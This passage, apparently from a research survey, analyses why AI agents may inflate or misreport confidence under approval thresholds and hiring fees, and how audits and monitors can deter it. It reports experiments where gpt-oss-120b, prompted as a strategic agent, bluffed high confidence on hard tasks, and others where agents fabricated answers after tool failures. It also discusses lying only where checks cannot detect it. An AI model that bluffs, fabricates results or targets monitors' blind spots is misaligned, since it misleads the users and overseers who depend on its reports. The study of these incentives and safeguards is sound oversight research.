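With weights of 1 and 0.04, every agent reports its true chance plus 0.02, up to a maximum of 1. For other smoothly rising approval rules, the shift is approximately this amount times the task reward times the slope of the rule, as long as w_A is small relative to w_C.

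Detecting a shift of 0.02 in the reports would take about 15,000 outcomes, but a developer who knows the weights can subtract it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, point out that under the Brier rule, publishing one constant lets every reader recalibrate the reports. Under the logarithmic rule, the shift depends on the agent's probability. With the same weights, it is about 0.01 at even odds and 0.004 at 90%.

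This rule filters changes poorly. The developer would approve 32% of the changes that have a 30% chance of working and reject 8% of those with a 90% chance.

An agent can learn to inflate its reports without calculating any of this. Under a smooth rule that rises around the agent's true chance, any training method that steadily increases reward ends at a report above the truth. With a sharp threshold, moving from 0.65 to 0.66 makes the report slightly less accurate and gains nothing, so training that makes only small improvements can stay at the truth. But reports usually vary from one attempt to the next, and training rewards the ones that happen to reach 0.8. The researchers prove that if this variation follows a bell curve, training pushes the average report up from the truth. They also give examples with lopsided variation where training doesn't push the average or pushes it down.

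### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

The trilemma in the paper's title is that an agent can't fully achieve three things at once:

- Helpfulness: it always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- Calibration: it always reports its true chance of success.
- Autonomy: the principal always approves its action.

Suppose the most useful change is a rewrite with a 65% chance of working, while a small patch has a 90% chance. The agent can propose the rewrite, report 65% confidence and wait for the developer, which sacrifices autonomy. It can propose the rewrite but report 80%, which sacrifices calibration. Or it can propose the patch and truthfully report 90%, which sacrifices helpfulness.

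The proof requires some tasks on which the best action's chance of success is below the threshold. On those tasks, helpfulness requires the agent to choose the best action and calibration requires it to report that action's true chance, so the principal rejects the report. The claim that any two of the three are possible also requires each of these tasks to have a safer action that clears the threshold. The analysis of incentives assumes that the agent knows its true chance and the principal doesn't.

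The impossibility is nearly true by definition, since an agent that truthfully reports a confidence of 0.65 can't pass a threshold of 0.8. It is also less of a loss than it sounds, because a developer who sets a threshold doesn't want the agent to act alone every time. The result about incentives is more informative, because it predicts which of the three an agent will give up and how large the payoff from approval must be before it gives up calibration.

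In the theorem, an agent is calibrated only if each report matches the chance of success on that particular task. Most audits check only averages over many tasks. Suppose half of an agent's changes have a 95% chance of working and half have a 70% chance. If the agent reports 82.5% every time, it passes such an audit, and every change clears the developer's threshold.

The researchers also assume that the agent has already settled on the most useful action and chooses only what to report. Without this assumption, the agent can increase its payoff by giving up on the rewrite and reporting a confidence of 0, a flaw that Tan and colleagues found in training on the Brier loss alone. A developer who trained an agent on this payoff would need to add a reward for success. She would then have to check whether the agent could gain by combining a false report with a substituted action, which the researchers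 leave open.

### Raising the bar to absorb the exaggeration

When an agent receives a reward for approval on top of a strictly proper score, telling the truth is optimal for every agent only if the probability of approval doesn't depend on the report. An approval rule that ignores the report can't separate good changes from bad ones. A developer who wants to use the reports therefore has to accept some distortion, but she can still look for the approval rule that gives her the best decisions.

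Suppose she gains 2 from a merged change that works, loses 3 from one that fails, and gets nothing from rejecting a change. She breaks even when the chance of success is 0.6, so she wants to approve every change above 0.6 and none below. She can achieve this by setting the threshold for reported confidence at 0.8. Agents between 0.6 and 0.8 exaggerate and get approved, agents below 0.6 would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval, and agents above 0.8 tell the truth. Her decisions are as good as if she could see every agent's true chance of success.

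For a break-even chance p_min, the right threshold under the Brier rule is

r₀ = p_min + √(w_A R/w_C).

A rule whose approval probability follows a straight line can't match this, because it shifts all reports by the same amount and spreads approval across good and bad changes. A developer acting in her own interest therefore chooses a rule that makes agents exaggerate. This argument holds only if approval is worth the same to the agent on every task. If rewards differ between tasks, so does the cutoff, and a single threshold may not sort them all correctly.

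Lovén and Tarkoma, who also co-wrote the trilemma paper, extend the result to every strictly proper scoring rule. They set the threshold at the report where the score a break-even agent expects to lose by exaggerating equals the value of approval, and call this report the reserve. The reserve doesn't depend on how common good and bad agents are. With a break-even chance of 0.6 and an approval value of 0.04, it is 0.8 under the Brier rule but 0.73 under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes overconfidence more.

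They also show that a sharp threshold is one of several best rules. The approval probability can instead rise over a range of reports, provided it climbs steeply enough as reports approach the reserve. In the Brier example, it could rise in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.7 to one at 0.8. With a gentler slope, agents just above break-even would report less than the level that guarantees approval and would sometimes be turned away, although the loss is small if the slope is just below the required one.

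The solution requires the developer to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If she sets the bar at 0.8 believing this value is 0.04, and it is really 0.09, agents with chances as low as 0.5 will get through. If it is really 0.01, she will turn away agents with chances between 0.6 and 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma list this as a limit on applying the result to deployed systems, since the weights on approval and accuracy come from the agent's training. Their model also covers only a single decision with a single probability.

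When the developer's break-even probability is high, she may not be able to set the threshold far enough above it. If she breaks even at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the Brier threshold rises to 1, so she must reject every agent that doesn't claim certainty. If approval is then worth 0.09 to the agents, even those with a 70% chance will claim certainty, and no threshold can separate them from those at 0.8 or above. Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving claims of certainty only some of the time. Approving four in nine reduces the value of claiming certainty from 0.09 to 0.04, which again deters everyone below 0.8, but the developer also turns away more than half of the good changes. The logarithmic rule avoids the problem because an agent that claims certainty without being certain faces an unlimited expected loss.

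Raising the threshold also leaves the reports false. This is harmless if the developer uses the number once and discards it, but not if someone else relies on it, such as a clinician reading a triage score, or if it is averaged with others or used to set an insurance premium. Many agents with different beliefs will have reported the same 0.8, so no correction can recover what each of them believed.

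### Testing the payoff by selecting answers

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* reports an experiment that tested the predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers gave it 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming, and sampled up to 32 answers to each. A program scored every answer with the payoff above, using the correct solution to calculate the Brier loss, and kept the answer with the highest payoff. The experiment covered 540 configurations, which combined six settings for the number of answers sampled, six weights on approval, three thresholds and five random seeds.

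With 32 answers to choose from, giving approval four times the weight of accuracy raised the average Brier loss by 41% compared with giving it no weight. The selected answers clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's usual success rate was below 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% when there was only one answer to choose from. Inflation rose with the weight on approval until approval counted as much as accuracy, then levelled off, as the threshold formula predicts.

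Two controls support the explanation. When approval had no weight, choosing among 32 answers halved the Brier loss, so selection alone did not worsen calibration. The clustering disappeared when the program picked an answer at random.

All five of the researchers' hypotheses passed, with standardised effect sizes from 1.10 to 5.35. The largest comes from the test of whether confidence inflation is concentrated on tasks below the threshold. The researchers caution that this figure is overstated because they calculated it over individual answers instead of averages for each task. Random selection produced an even larger effect on the same test (6.47) because the model was already overconfident on hard tasks, so the test gives no evidence that the reward for approval caused the inflation. The researchers also disclosed that they revised two of the five tests after committing to the original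 versions.

All five results held when the whole experiment was repeated with Gemma 2 and Yi, two open-weight models with 9 billion parameters. On both models, the least clear-cut result was that inflation rose steadily with the weight on approval. Yi replaced a Mistral model that produced too much unreadable output.

The program selected answers directly for their payoff, and no model chose to exaggerate, so the result mainly confirms that a model's output includes answers with inflated confidence and that this payoff favours them. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. They had found its stated confidence useless, because 93% of the selected answers claimed a confidence of 1 and the rest 0.95, whether or not they were right. The experiment did not test whether training on such a payoff would teach a model to inflate the confidence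 it states.

### Earlier work on forecasts that drive decisions

Economists and computer scientists had already found that a proper scoring rule can fail when someone acts on the forecast. Lovén and Tarkoma credit Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with showing this in 2010 for decision markets, where forecasts determine which action to take.

The failure can occur even if the expert doesn't care which action the principal takes. Suppose a developer asks the expert how likely each of two fixes is to work, tries the one with the higher forecast, and pays 1 minus the Brier loss on that forecast. The expert believes that fix A has a 60% chance of working and fix B a 10% chance. If it reports these beliefs, the developer tries A and the expert's expected payment is 0.76. If it instead reports 0% for A and 10% for B, she tries B and its expected payment rises to 0.91, because B's outcome is easier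 to predict. The developer ends up with the worse fix because she observes only the outcome of the fix she tries, so she can't score the false forecast for A.

Yiling Chen and colleagues found a way around this in 2014. The principal commits to choosing at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each score by the probability of the action she took. For example, she might try the favoured fix 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, multiplying the score by 20 when she tries the other. Each forecast's expected contribution to the score then doesn't depend on how likely she is to choose that action, so the expert can't gain by steering her.

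The method requires the principal to sometimes take an action she believes is worse, which a developer can't accept if one of the options could delete the customer database. She must also be able to make an occasional very large payment. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* points out that the method doesn't solve the approval problem either. Dividing by a probability corrects the principal's payments, but the agent's separate benefit from acting still rises with its chance of approval.

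*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Craig Boutilier, 2011) deals with experts who do care about the decision. Such an expert has a utility for each decision and, without a suitable scoring rule, would misreport to bring about the one it prefers. Boutilier adds compensation to the score to offset this interest. In the threshold example, the developer would deduct 0.04 from the agent's reward whenever she approved its change. This would cancel the agent's gain from approval, so only the Brier score would depend on its report, and a truthful 0.65 would be its best answer.

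The charge has to match the agent's stake, so the developer needs the same information as when she raises the approval threshold. The agent must also be able to pay, and Lovén and Tarkoma note that it can't if it has no budget and its training has already fixed its rewards. They prove that where a suitable threshold exists, the charge makes the agent's reports truthful but doesn't improve the developer's approval decisions. The charge is therefore useful mainly when other people use the reported confidence numbers.

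Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that when a report determines the decision, a principal can get a truthful estimate of how good the recommended action will be, but not of how good the alternatives would be. The combined reward that Damani and colleagues used in training has the same limit. It gets an agent to recommend the action with the highest chance of success and state that chance correctly, but it doesn't give the developer reliable estimates for the other options. It also stops working if the agent has its own reasons to prefer one of them.

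### Taking away the chance or the reason to exaggerate

The trilemma paper proposes two ways out, which both keep helpfulness and calibration but give up some autonomy. The first is commitment, where the principal, before the agent reports, fixes the threshold and lists the actions the agent may take in each situation. The agent acts alone if its best action is on the list and clears the threshold. Otherwise it passes the task to a person or a more capable system, which carries out the best action. The agent must always report truthfully, and a verifier blocks any departure from the plan.

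Commitment takes the delegate's time and delivers full helpfulness only if the delegate is competent. Reviewers who approve uncertain cases without reading them would defeat the purpose. Verification is a larger difficulty, because an agent that believes 0.65 still gains by reporting 0.8, and the verifier would have to know the agent's true belief to stop it. The researchers state that they assume enforcement and don't derive it from the agent's incentives. Commitment isn't an option where nobody can check individual reports. Lovén and Tarkoma also state that they assume enforcement when they discuss commitment. They add that letting the agent make its own commitment in advance wouldn't help, because it would commit to the same exaggerated reports.

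The second solution is to separate the roles. One component, the actor, chooses the action, and another, the critic, reports the confidence. Developers train the critic only on accuracy, so approval of the action doesn't affect its reward, and it earns the most reward by reporting its true confidence. In the basic version, however, the developer drops any task the critic scores below the threshold and loses whatever value that task would have had.

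The critic must also know what the actor knows, so this approach fails when the relevant information exists only in the actor's computation. Small errors matter more for safety than for calibration. The share of tasks the critic wrongly lets through grows roughly in proportion to its typical error, while its calibration loss grows with the square of the error and so is much smaller when errors are small. A critic with errors of 0.05 has an extra Brier loss of only 0.0025, so it may look excellent on average while misjudging many of the tasks close to the threshold.

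In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma consider a different kind of separation, in which approval doesn't depend on the report. This fully restores honesty but prevents the principal from using reports to decide what to approve. Role separation lets her use them, because the critic's report decides whether the action goes ahead but the critic's reward doesn't depend on that decision. However, she can no longer ask the actor directly, so she needs a second source with the same information.

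The other two proposals reduce the problem but don't remove it. Asking several agents with related information can reveal a suspicious cluster of reports at the threshold. But if every agent adds the same amount to its reported confidence, the reports look like honest ones from slightly better agents. Finding a cluster also helps only if the principal can act on it. An agent that can choose among evaluators may also look for the one that gives the most favourable rating.

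The other proposal is to choose a scoring rule that penalizes exaggeration more heavily, which limits how much the agent exaggerates. Putting more weight on accuracy has a similar effect. If the calibration weight in the threshold example rises from 1 to 4, the developer can lower the bar from 0.8 to 0.7 and still approve exactly the changes above 0.6. However, Tan and colleagues found that putting too much weight on the Brier loss in training can lead a model to give up on hard questions.

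## Confidence reports when the principal can only hire or refuse

An approval threshold combined with a calibration score penalizes an agent for exaggerating its confidence. A developer who buys work from another company's agent usually can't impose that penalty, because she can't score the agent's reports in training or fine it for a wrong one. After hearing how confident the agent is, she can only hire it or do the job herself.

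### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff, it binds nobody and it can't be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a message can convey when the person who has the information and the person who acts on it want different things.

Suppose an agent knows how many hours of computing time a job needs. The developer decides how many to provide, but she knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She wants to provide exactly what the job needs, while the agent wants 5 hours more than that. If she provided whatever the agent requested, an agent with a 40-hour job would ask for 45. If she subtracted 5 from every request, it would ask for 50, so she can't get an exact figure this way.

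The principal can get a rough report of the job's size. The agent says only whether the job is small (under about 13 hours), medium (13 to 47) or large (over 47), and she provides the middle of that range, which is about 7, 30 or 73 hours. An agent with a 40-hour job would like 45 hours, but it does better to say "medium" and get 30 than to say "large" and get 73, because 30 is closer to 45. At each boundary, the agent is indifferent between the two neighboring reports. With a job of 13.3 hours, for example, it wants 18.3, which is halfway between 6.7 and 30. Each range is 20 hours wider than the one below it, so reports of larger jobs are less precise.

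If the agent wants 10 extra hours, only two ranges are possible, below and above 30 hours. If it wants 25 or more, she learns nothing from what it says. Crawford and Sobel prove that communication always takes this form of ranges, and that under some further assumptions the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

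An agent that earns a fee whenever someone hires it is a more extreme case. It wants the job whatever its chance of success, so overstating its confidence never hurts it. In a single encounter, its report carries no information unless some agents are honest for reasons unrelated to the fee.

Repeat business might make an agent's confidence reports more honest. Joel Sobel showed in 1985 that someone who deals with the same listener many times may tell the truth so as to be believed later. But reputation can also do harm. In a 2003 model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him, and his desire to look good can lead them to stop hiring him altogether.

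### A fee, and two things the user doesn't know

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. In each round of their game, the agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and so knows its true chance of success. It reports high or low confidence, and the user then hires it for a fixed fee or does the task herself, which always works but takes effort. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails.

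The user is uncertain about the agent's honesty and its ability. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. An able agent finds more of the tasks easy. The user learns whether the agent can do a task only if she hires it. In this game, the only restraint on the agent's reports is how they affect her beliefs about it, though an audit could add a second.

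### The last round

Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the developer. Doing it herself costs 6, which leaves her 4. Hiring the agent costs 2, so she expects 10p − 2 if the agent succeeds with probability p. Hiring is better when p is above 0.6. The agent succeeds with probability 0.3 on hard tasks and 0.9 on easy ones, so she wants to hire it only for the easy ones.

In the last round a strategic agent has no future business to protect, so it always reports high confidence. Suppose 40% of tasks are easy and half of agents are honest. Out of 100 tasks, agents report high confidence on all 40 easy ones and on the 30 hard ones that go to strategic agents. Of these 70 tasks, 45 would succeed (36 easy and 9 hard). The chance of success after a high report is therefore 0.643, and the principal hires.

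If only a fifth of agents are honest, there are 48 bluffs instead of 30. An agent that reports high confidence now has a 50.4/88, or 0.573, chance of finishing the task, so the principal refuses everyone. She does all 100 tasks herself, including the 40 that an agent would have finished nine times out of ten.

With these payoffs, the principal hires as long as the high reports include no more bluffs than easy tasks. When 40% of tasks are easy, that requires at least a third of agents to be honest. If more than half of tasks were easy, she would hire even if every agent were strategic.

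### Why honest reporting breaks down earlier

Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds, with the second representing all later interactions. They prove that strategic agents don't report honestly in the first round either.

Suppose agents reported their confidence honestly and the developer knew it. Every high report would then come from an easy task. Since even easy tasks fail one time in ten, she would put any failure after a high report down to bad luck and think no worse of the agent. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without penalty, so it would have no reason to report honestly.

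The proof excludes last-round outcomes that are worse for both sides than another available outcome. Without that restriction, honest reporting is still possible, but only where the report doesn't affect the agent's payoff.

### When the agent always bluffs

How much an agent loses by bluffing depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. Suppose a third of agents are able and find 80% of tasks easy, while the rest find 20% easy, so that agents find 40% of tasks easy on average. Suppose also that half the agents at each ability level are honest, and the other half are strategic and always claim high confidence.

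| After the first round | Chance the agent is honest | Chance it is able | What a high report implies next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 50% | 33% | 0.64 |
| High report, then success | 40% | 56% | 0.68 |
| High report, then failure | 8% | 20% | 0.50 |

A success makes the agent look more able but less honest to the principal, because strategic agents send more of the high reports. Overall, she trusts it enough to hire it again after a success but not after a failure.

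A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff, which earns the fee now but carries a 70% chance of failing and losing the next fee. Or it can admit that the task is hard and earn nothing now. When all the other strategic agents bluff, only honest agents admit this, so an agent that does is sure to be hired next time. Bluffing is the better choice if the current fee is worth more to the agent than 70% of the next one. An agent that values the two fees equally therefore always bluffs, even though it would lose the developer's trust if it failed.

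A better reputation doesn't make the agent more careful. If the developer would keep hiring it even after a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future. At the other extreme, a high report loses the developer's trust whether or not the task succeeds, and the agent then bluffs on every hard task only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

More patient agents bluff on some hard tasks and not others. If they never bluffed, an agent would lose nothing by bluffing, and if they always did, it would lose more than it gained. In the example, they bluff on 43% of hard tasks. At that rate, an agent that admits a task is hard looks more honest but less able, and the developer is indifferent between hiring it next time and refusing. Among agents that value the current fee at less than 70% of the next, greater patience doesn't change the 43% rate.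 It changes how often the indifferent developer hires them again.

These results assume that the user thinks only about the current round. A user who looked ahead might sometimes hire an agent just to find out how good it is.

### Why an agent might understate its confidence

The user learns nothing about an agent she refuses, so an agent that expects to fail may prefer to be refused. Human experts have a similar motive in a 2015 economic model by Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis, where an expert advises against acting because nobody can then find out whether the expert was right.

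When the user can only hire or refuse, the reports in the Confidence Game can be reversed. Strategic agents then report low confidence on easy tasks and sometimes high confidence on hard ones. The user expects this and prefers to hire after a low report. An agent with an easy task is therefore hired and probably succeeds, while an agent that claims high confidence on a hard task is refused before it can fail.

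Honest agents report high confidence only on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports, making high confidence a sign of a hard task, only if they outnumber the honest ones. If h is the share of honest agents, the rate at which strategic agents claim high confidence on hard tasks must exceed their rate on easy tasks by at least h/(1 − h). This difference is 25 percentage points if a fifth of agents are honest and 100 if half are.

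This kind of understatement therefore always comes with exaggeration on other tasks. It also requires users and agents to settle on reading "low" as a recommendation, which seems unlikely between a developer and a commercial agent.

### What a language model did in the same position

Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b play the agent. They told the model that it was a strategic, high-ability agent and that it should maximize its fees over two rounds. They also gave it its true chance of success on the current task, either 0.85 or 0.15, and asked it to report one of those two numbers. A false report therefore couldn't come from the model misjudging its own ability. A formula took the place of the user, and the model reported once per prompt without getting a reply.

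The researchers varied how honest and how able the user thought the agent was, and how much the first fee counted relative to the second. In each of the 100 resulting situations, they collected 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one. The model claimed high confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and on 56.0% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. In 75 of the 100 situations, it bluffed at least half the time.

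The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the 16 situations where users trusted the agent and the first fee counted most, bluffing every time was the only equilibrium, but the model bluffed 71.6% of the time. Before each report, it had to write down the fees it expected from either choice. When its estimates favored one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But the estimates were too pessimistic. In situations where the user was certain to hire, the model put the chance of being hired after a high report at 68% on average.

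The results depend on the wording of the prompt. Bluffing on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86% across the five versions for which the researchers give rates, and the headline figure comes from the version with the least bluffing. They left out a sixth version that did not explain what the user wanted. Under that prompt, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent reports the opposite of the truth. The experiment could not test the theory of understatement, because the model almost never understated.

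#### Questions the model had to answer itself

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. The researchers asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once plainly and once as a task within the game, and let it state any confidence from 0 to 1. They collected 1,088 pairs of responses, covering 478 questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
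|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong (points) | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Right answers among those with confidence of 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from the model getting more questions wrong in the game, and the researchers couldn't establish why. A longer, more distracting prompt might explain the extra errors, but bluffing doesn't, since a wrong answer brings the agent no advantage.

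The loss of discrimination is better evidence of strategic reporting, and it matters more to a user. When asked plainly, the model was much more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In the game, that difference halved, and 56% of its confidence reports were exactly 1.

On questions where the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, it claimed at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. The rate was 62% when it was told its chances under a similarly worded prompt. Some of the 65% may be due to chance, because a model that happens to give an unusually low number once will tend to give a higher one when asked again.

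### What the bluffing costs the user

The researchers then calculated how much a user would lose because of these reports over two rounds. They compared her with a user whose agents were all honest and with one who had no agent. The difference between those two users' outcomes is the potential value of delegation, and a user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of it.

In the earlier example, if all agents were honest, the developer would hire for the 40% of tasks that are easy and average 5.2 per task, which is 1.2 more than if she did every task herself. When half of agents are honest and the rest always bluff, she averages 4.3, so she loses 0.9 of the possible 1.2. Knowing that some agents bluff doesn't help her, because she can't tell which high reports are bluffs, and hiring after a high report is still her best choice.

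When only a fifth of agents are honest, a developer who believed every high report would average 3.76. If she understood the bluffing, she would refuse every agent and get 4, the same as having no agent. That is 0.24 better, but she still loses the other 1.2 because the reports no longer show which tasks are easy.

The researchers calculated that 71% of the loss was unavoidable. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agents bluffed, and how many were honest and able, would lose almost half of what delegation could have been worth. The unavoidable share rose from 59% when users thought a tenth of agents were honest to 95% when they thought nine tenths were.

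Better agents reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. If every agent was strategic, a trusting user was better off with no agent unless at least 64% of agents were able. Even if all of them were able, she lost 36% of the possible gain. When more than 73% were able, she did better than a user who knew about the bluffing but underestimated how many agents were able, because that user turned away too many good agents.

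The 68% loss is an average over the researchers' grid of beliefs, not an estimate for any actual market. Only the first round uses the model's measured reports. For the second, the researchers assumed that strategic agents always bluff, and about two thirds of the loss occurs in that round. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, although in a smaller test the model bluffed 11 percentage points less when told that its ability was low. With the prompt that produced the least informative reports, the loss was 85%.

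### Whether deployed agents chase fees

gpt-oss-120b bluffed after a prompt told it that it was strategic, that its report needn't match the truth and that it should maximize its fees. The experiment shows that the model can carry out such a role fairly coherently. It doesn't show that an agent would take up the role by itself.

A company could assign the role deliberately. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could influence the reports through system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that the user never sees. Without such prompts, the model would have to acquire something like an interest in being hired from its training, since the fee goes to the company that runs it.

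Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, describe how a related interest could arise. They model an AI adviser as acting on preferences, shaped by its training and tuning, that its user doesn't control and may not share. Developers typically judge such advisers by how helpful an answer seems before anyone knows the outcome, which can reward convincing answers over balanced ones. In one of their examples, a rational user gains nothing from an adviser that gives only accurate information.

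An adviser like this differs from the agent in the Confidence Game because its payoff is settled when the conversation ends. It might exaggerate to please the user, and it would have no reason to hold back to protect its reputation. The company does have a reputation to protect, and it can retrain a model whose promises annoy customers. This works only if customers notice the failures and trace them to overstated confidence. The game also treats its single user as equivalent to many users who share everything they learn, but customers who each see only their own jobs seldom share that much.

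Arghal and colleagues argue that agents can acquire a motive to oversell themselves without anyone designing it. They cite earlier findings that training on human feedback produced manipulation, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These findings make a learned tendency to oversell plausible, but a model that flatters its users hasn't necessarily learned to raise its stated confidence when a job depends on it.

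Overconfidence alone would not show that training had taught a model to bluff, because gpt-oss-120b was already overconfident by 9.6 points when nobody had mentioned a fee. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one whenever a simulated user hires it and the other only for correct work. Researchers would ask both copies for their confidence without mentioning fees or strategy, sometimes before the user decides whether to hire and sometimes after she has committed. If the first copy reported more confidence than the second only when the decision was still open, and mainly on tasks it was likely to fail, training would have taught it to bluff.

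A separate experiment would be needed to test whether concern for reputation makes agents bluff less. The simulated user would remember failures in some training runs and forget them in others, and less bluffing in the runs where she remembered would be evidence that it does. Without such a result, a developer has little reason to expect the prospect of being hired again to keep an agent honest.

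## Checking a sample of reports

If a developer can only hire or refuse an agent, she learns that a report was false when the work fails, if she learns at all. If she can also audit, she can check a report directly, for example by reopening the files the agent claims to have reviewed. Auditing every report might take as long as doing the work herself, but checking a sample can be enough to deter lying if an agent loses more from a lie she catches than it gains from one she misses.

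### How often to check

Suppose a false report gains the agent g compared with the truth, and the developer checks each report with probability q. If she catches a false report, the agent forfeits g and loses a further F. On average, lying then earns the agent

(1 − q)g − qF

more than telling the truth. Truth is optimal when this is zero or less, which requires

q ≥ g/(F + g).

With g = 1 and F = 9, she must check one report in ten. The agent is indifferent at exactly that rate, so in practice she would check slightly more often.

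She also has to keep checking after the scheme starts to work. Suppose a check costs her 1 and catching a false report saves her 20. Once fewer than one report in twenty is false, a check costs more than it saves on average. She would then prefer to stop checking, and an agent that foresees this will lie.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a similar problem between an investor and a firm. Only the firm knows how well its project did, unless it pays for an audit, which always reveals the true result. If each possible announcement by the firm either always or never leads to an audit, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The firm either pays a fixed amount and isn't audited, or declares that it can't pay that amount, is audited and pays less.

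The firm is therefore audited when it makes the announcement that would let it pay less. Similarly, the developer should audit the agent when it claims to have reviewed every file. She can usually accept its admission that it left eleven files unread, unless it gains by looking less capable than it is.

Townsend then gave an example where random audits do better than guaranteed ones. A firm that has a good result but claims a bad one loses everything if it is audited. That penalty is more than enough to deter the lie when an audit is guaranteed, so the parties can audit a little less often and save the cost of the audits they skip. If they can make the penalty as severe as they like, they can bring the audit rate as close to zero as they like, but not to zero. With a penalty of 999 in the formula above, the developer would need to check only one report in a thousand.

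### When the agent is a program

Unlike a firm, an AI agent usually has no money to pay a fine, so the penalty has to be a lower reward in training or a loss of permissions. A training reward is only a number, so F can be very large. However, if audits are rare, most false reports in a batch of training runs still earn g, and it may take many runs for the occasional large penalty to outweigh them. Truthful reporting learned in training may also not carry over to real use if the model can tell the two apart. After release, the developer can at most withdraw all of the agent's permissions, which deters only an agent that responds to losing them.

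Checking can be much easier than it was for Townsend's investor. Where tool records exist, a script can compare every claim to have done a complete review with the files the agent opened. If q is 1, the condition holds even when F is zero, because a liar always forfeits its gain. The developer then needs to sample only the claims that a script can't check, such as a claim to have read a file carefully.

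Many checks miss some false reports, although Townsend assumed that they don't. If a check catches a false report with probability d, the chance of catching a lie falls from q to qd, and the required rate rises to

q ≥ g/[d(F + g)].

In the example with g = 1 and F = 9, the required rate of checking rises from one in ten to one in five if a check catches only half of false reports. The table gives the required rates for other penalties, also with g = 1.

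| Further penalty F | Check catches every false report | Check catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Checking every report is not enough |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% |

False alarms raise the required checking rate further because they penalize some honest reports. If a check wrongly flags a true report with probability f and the agent then loses F, the condition becomes q ≥ g/[d(F + g) − fF]. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the developer must check 24% of reports, and an honest agent loses about 0.22 per report on average.

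These formulas assume that a check is equally likely to catch any lie. But a script might catch every false claim to have read an unopened file and never catch a false claim to have read a file carefully. An agent that learned this would lie only about how carefully it read. d is zero for those lies, so no amount of checking would deter them.

### A monitor that checks every answer

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built an automated monitor and measured how much fabrication it prevented. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool call fail in each run. In 2,100 such runs, the agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time and reported failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time. In the other 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

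Fabrication depended more on the type of failure than on the model. When the tool denied permission, agents mostly admitted they had no answer (78.1%). When it returned only part of the data, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs. In one example, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was 48,750.

The monitor is a second, stronger model combined with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the model reviews each further step and can send the agent a correction. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor makes up to four checks:

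- Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them is there.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
- For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved.
- In the remaining cases, the model checks whether the agent answered the question it was asked.

After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. The researchers didn't test the final checks on their own, so some of the improvement may come from the corrections during the run. The monitor also adds computation. It made 6.4 model calls per run on average, while the agent took about 11 steps.

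With partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the fourth check didn't reduce it at all (40.7%). In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted because no error message had appeared. The code would also have accepted the total of 32,000, since it would have added up the same incomplete rows. Telling the model never to invent values didn't help either, and a status field for failed tools would also depend on the model detecting that something was missing.

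An early version of the monitor relied only on a model's judgment of whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues had a similar problem when they graded the runs. Two judge models that sorted 216 runs into categories such as "fabrication" or "retry loop" agreed on only 67% of them (kappa 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the judges instead compared each final answer with the known correct one, they agreed on 94% (kappa 0.91), so the researchers based their results on that comparison. Developers will likewise get more reliable audits by checking whether a specific value is right than by judging whether an agent behaved honestly.

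### Ledgers and receipts

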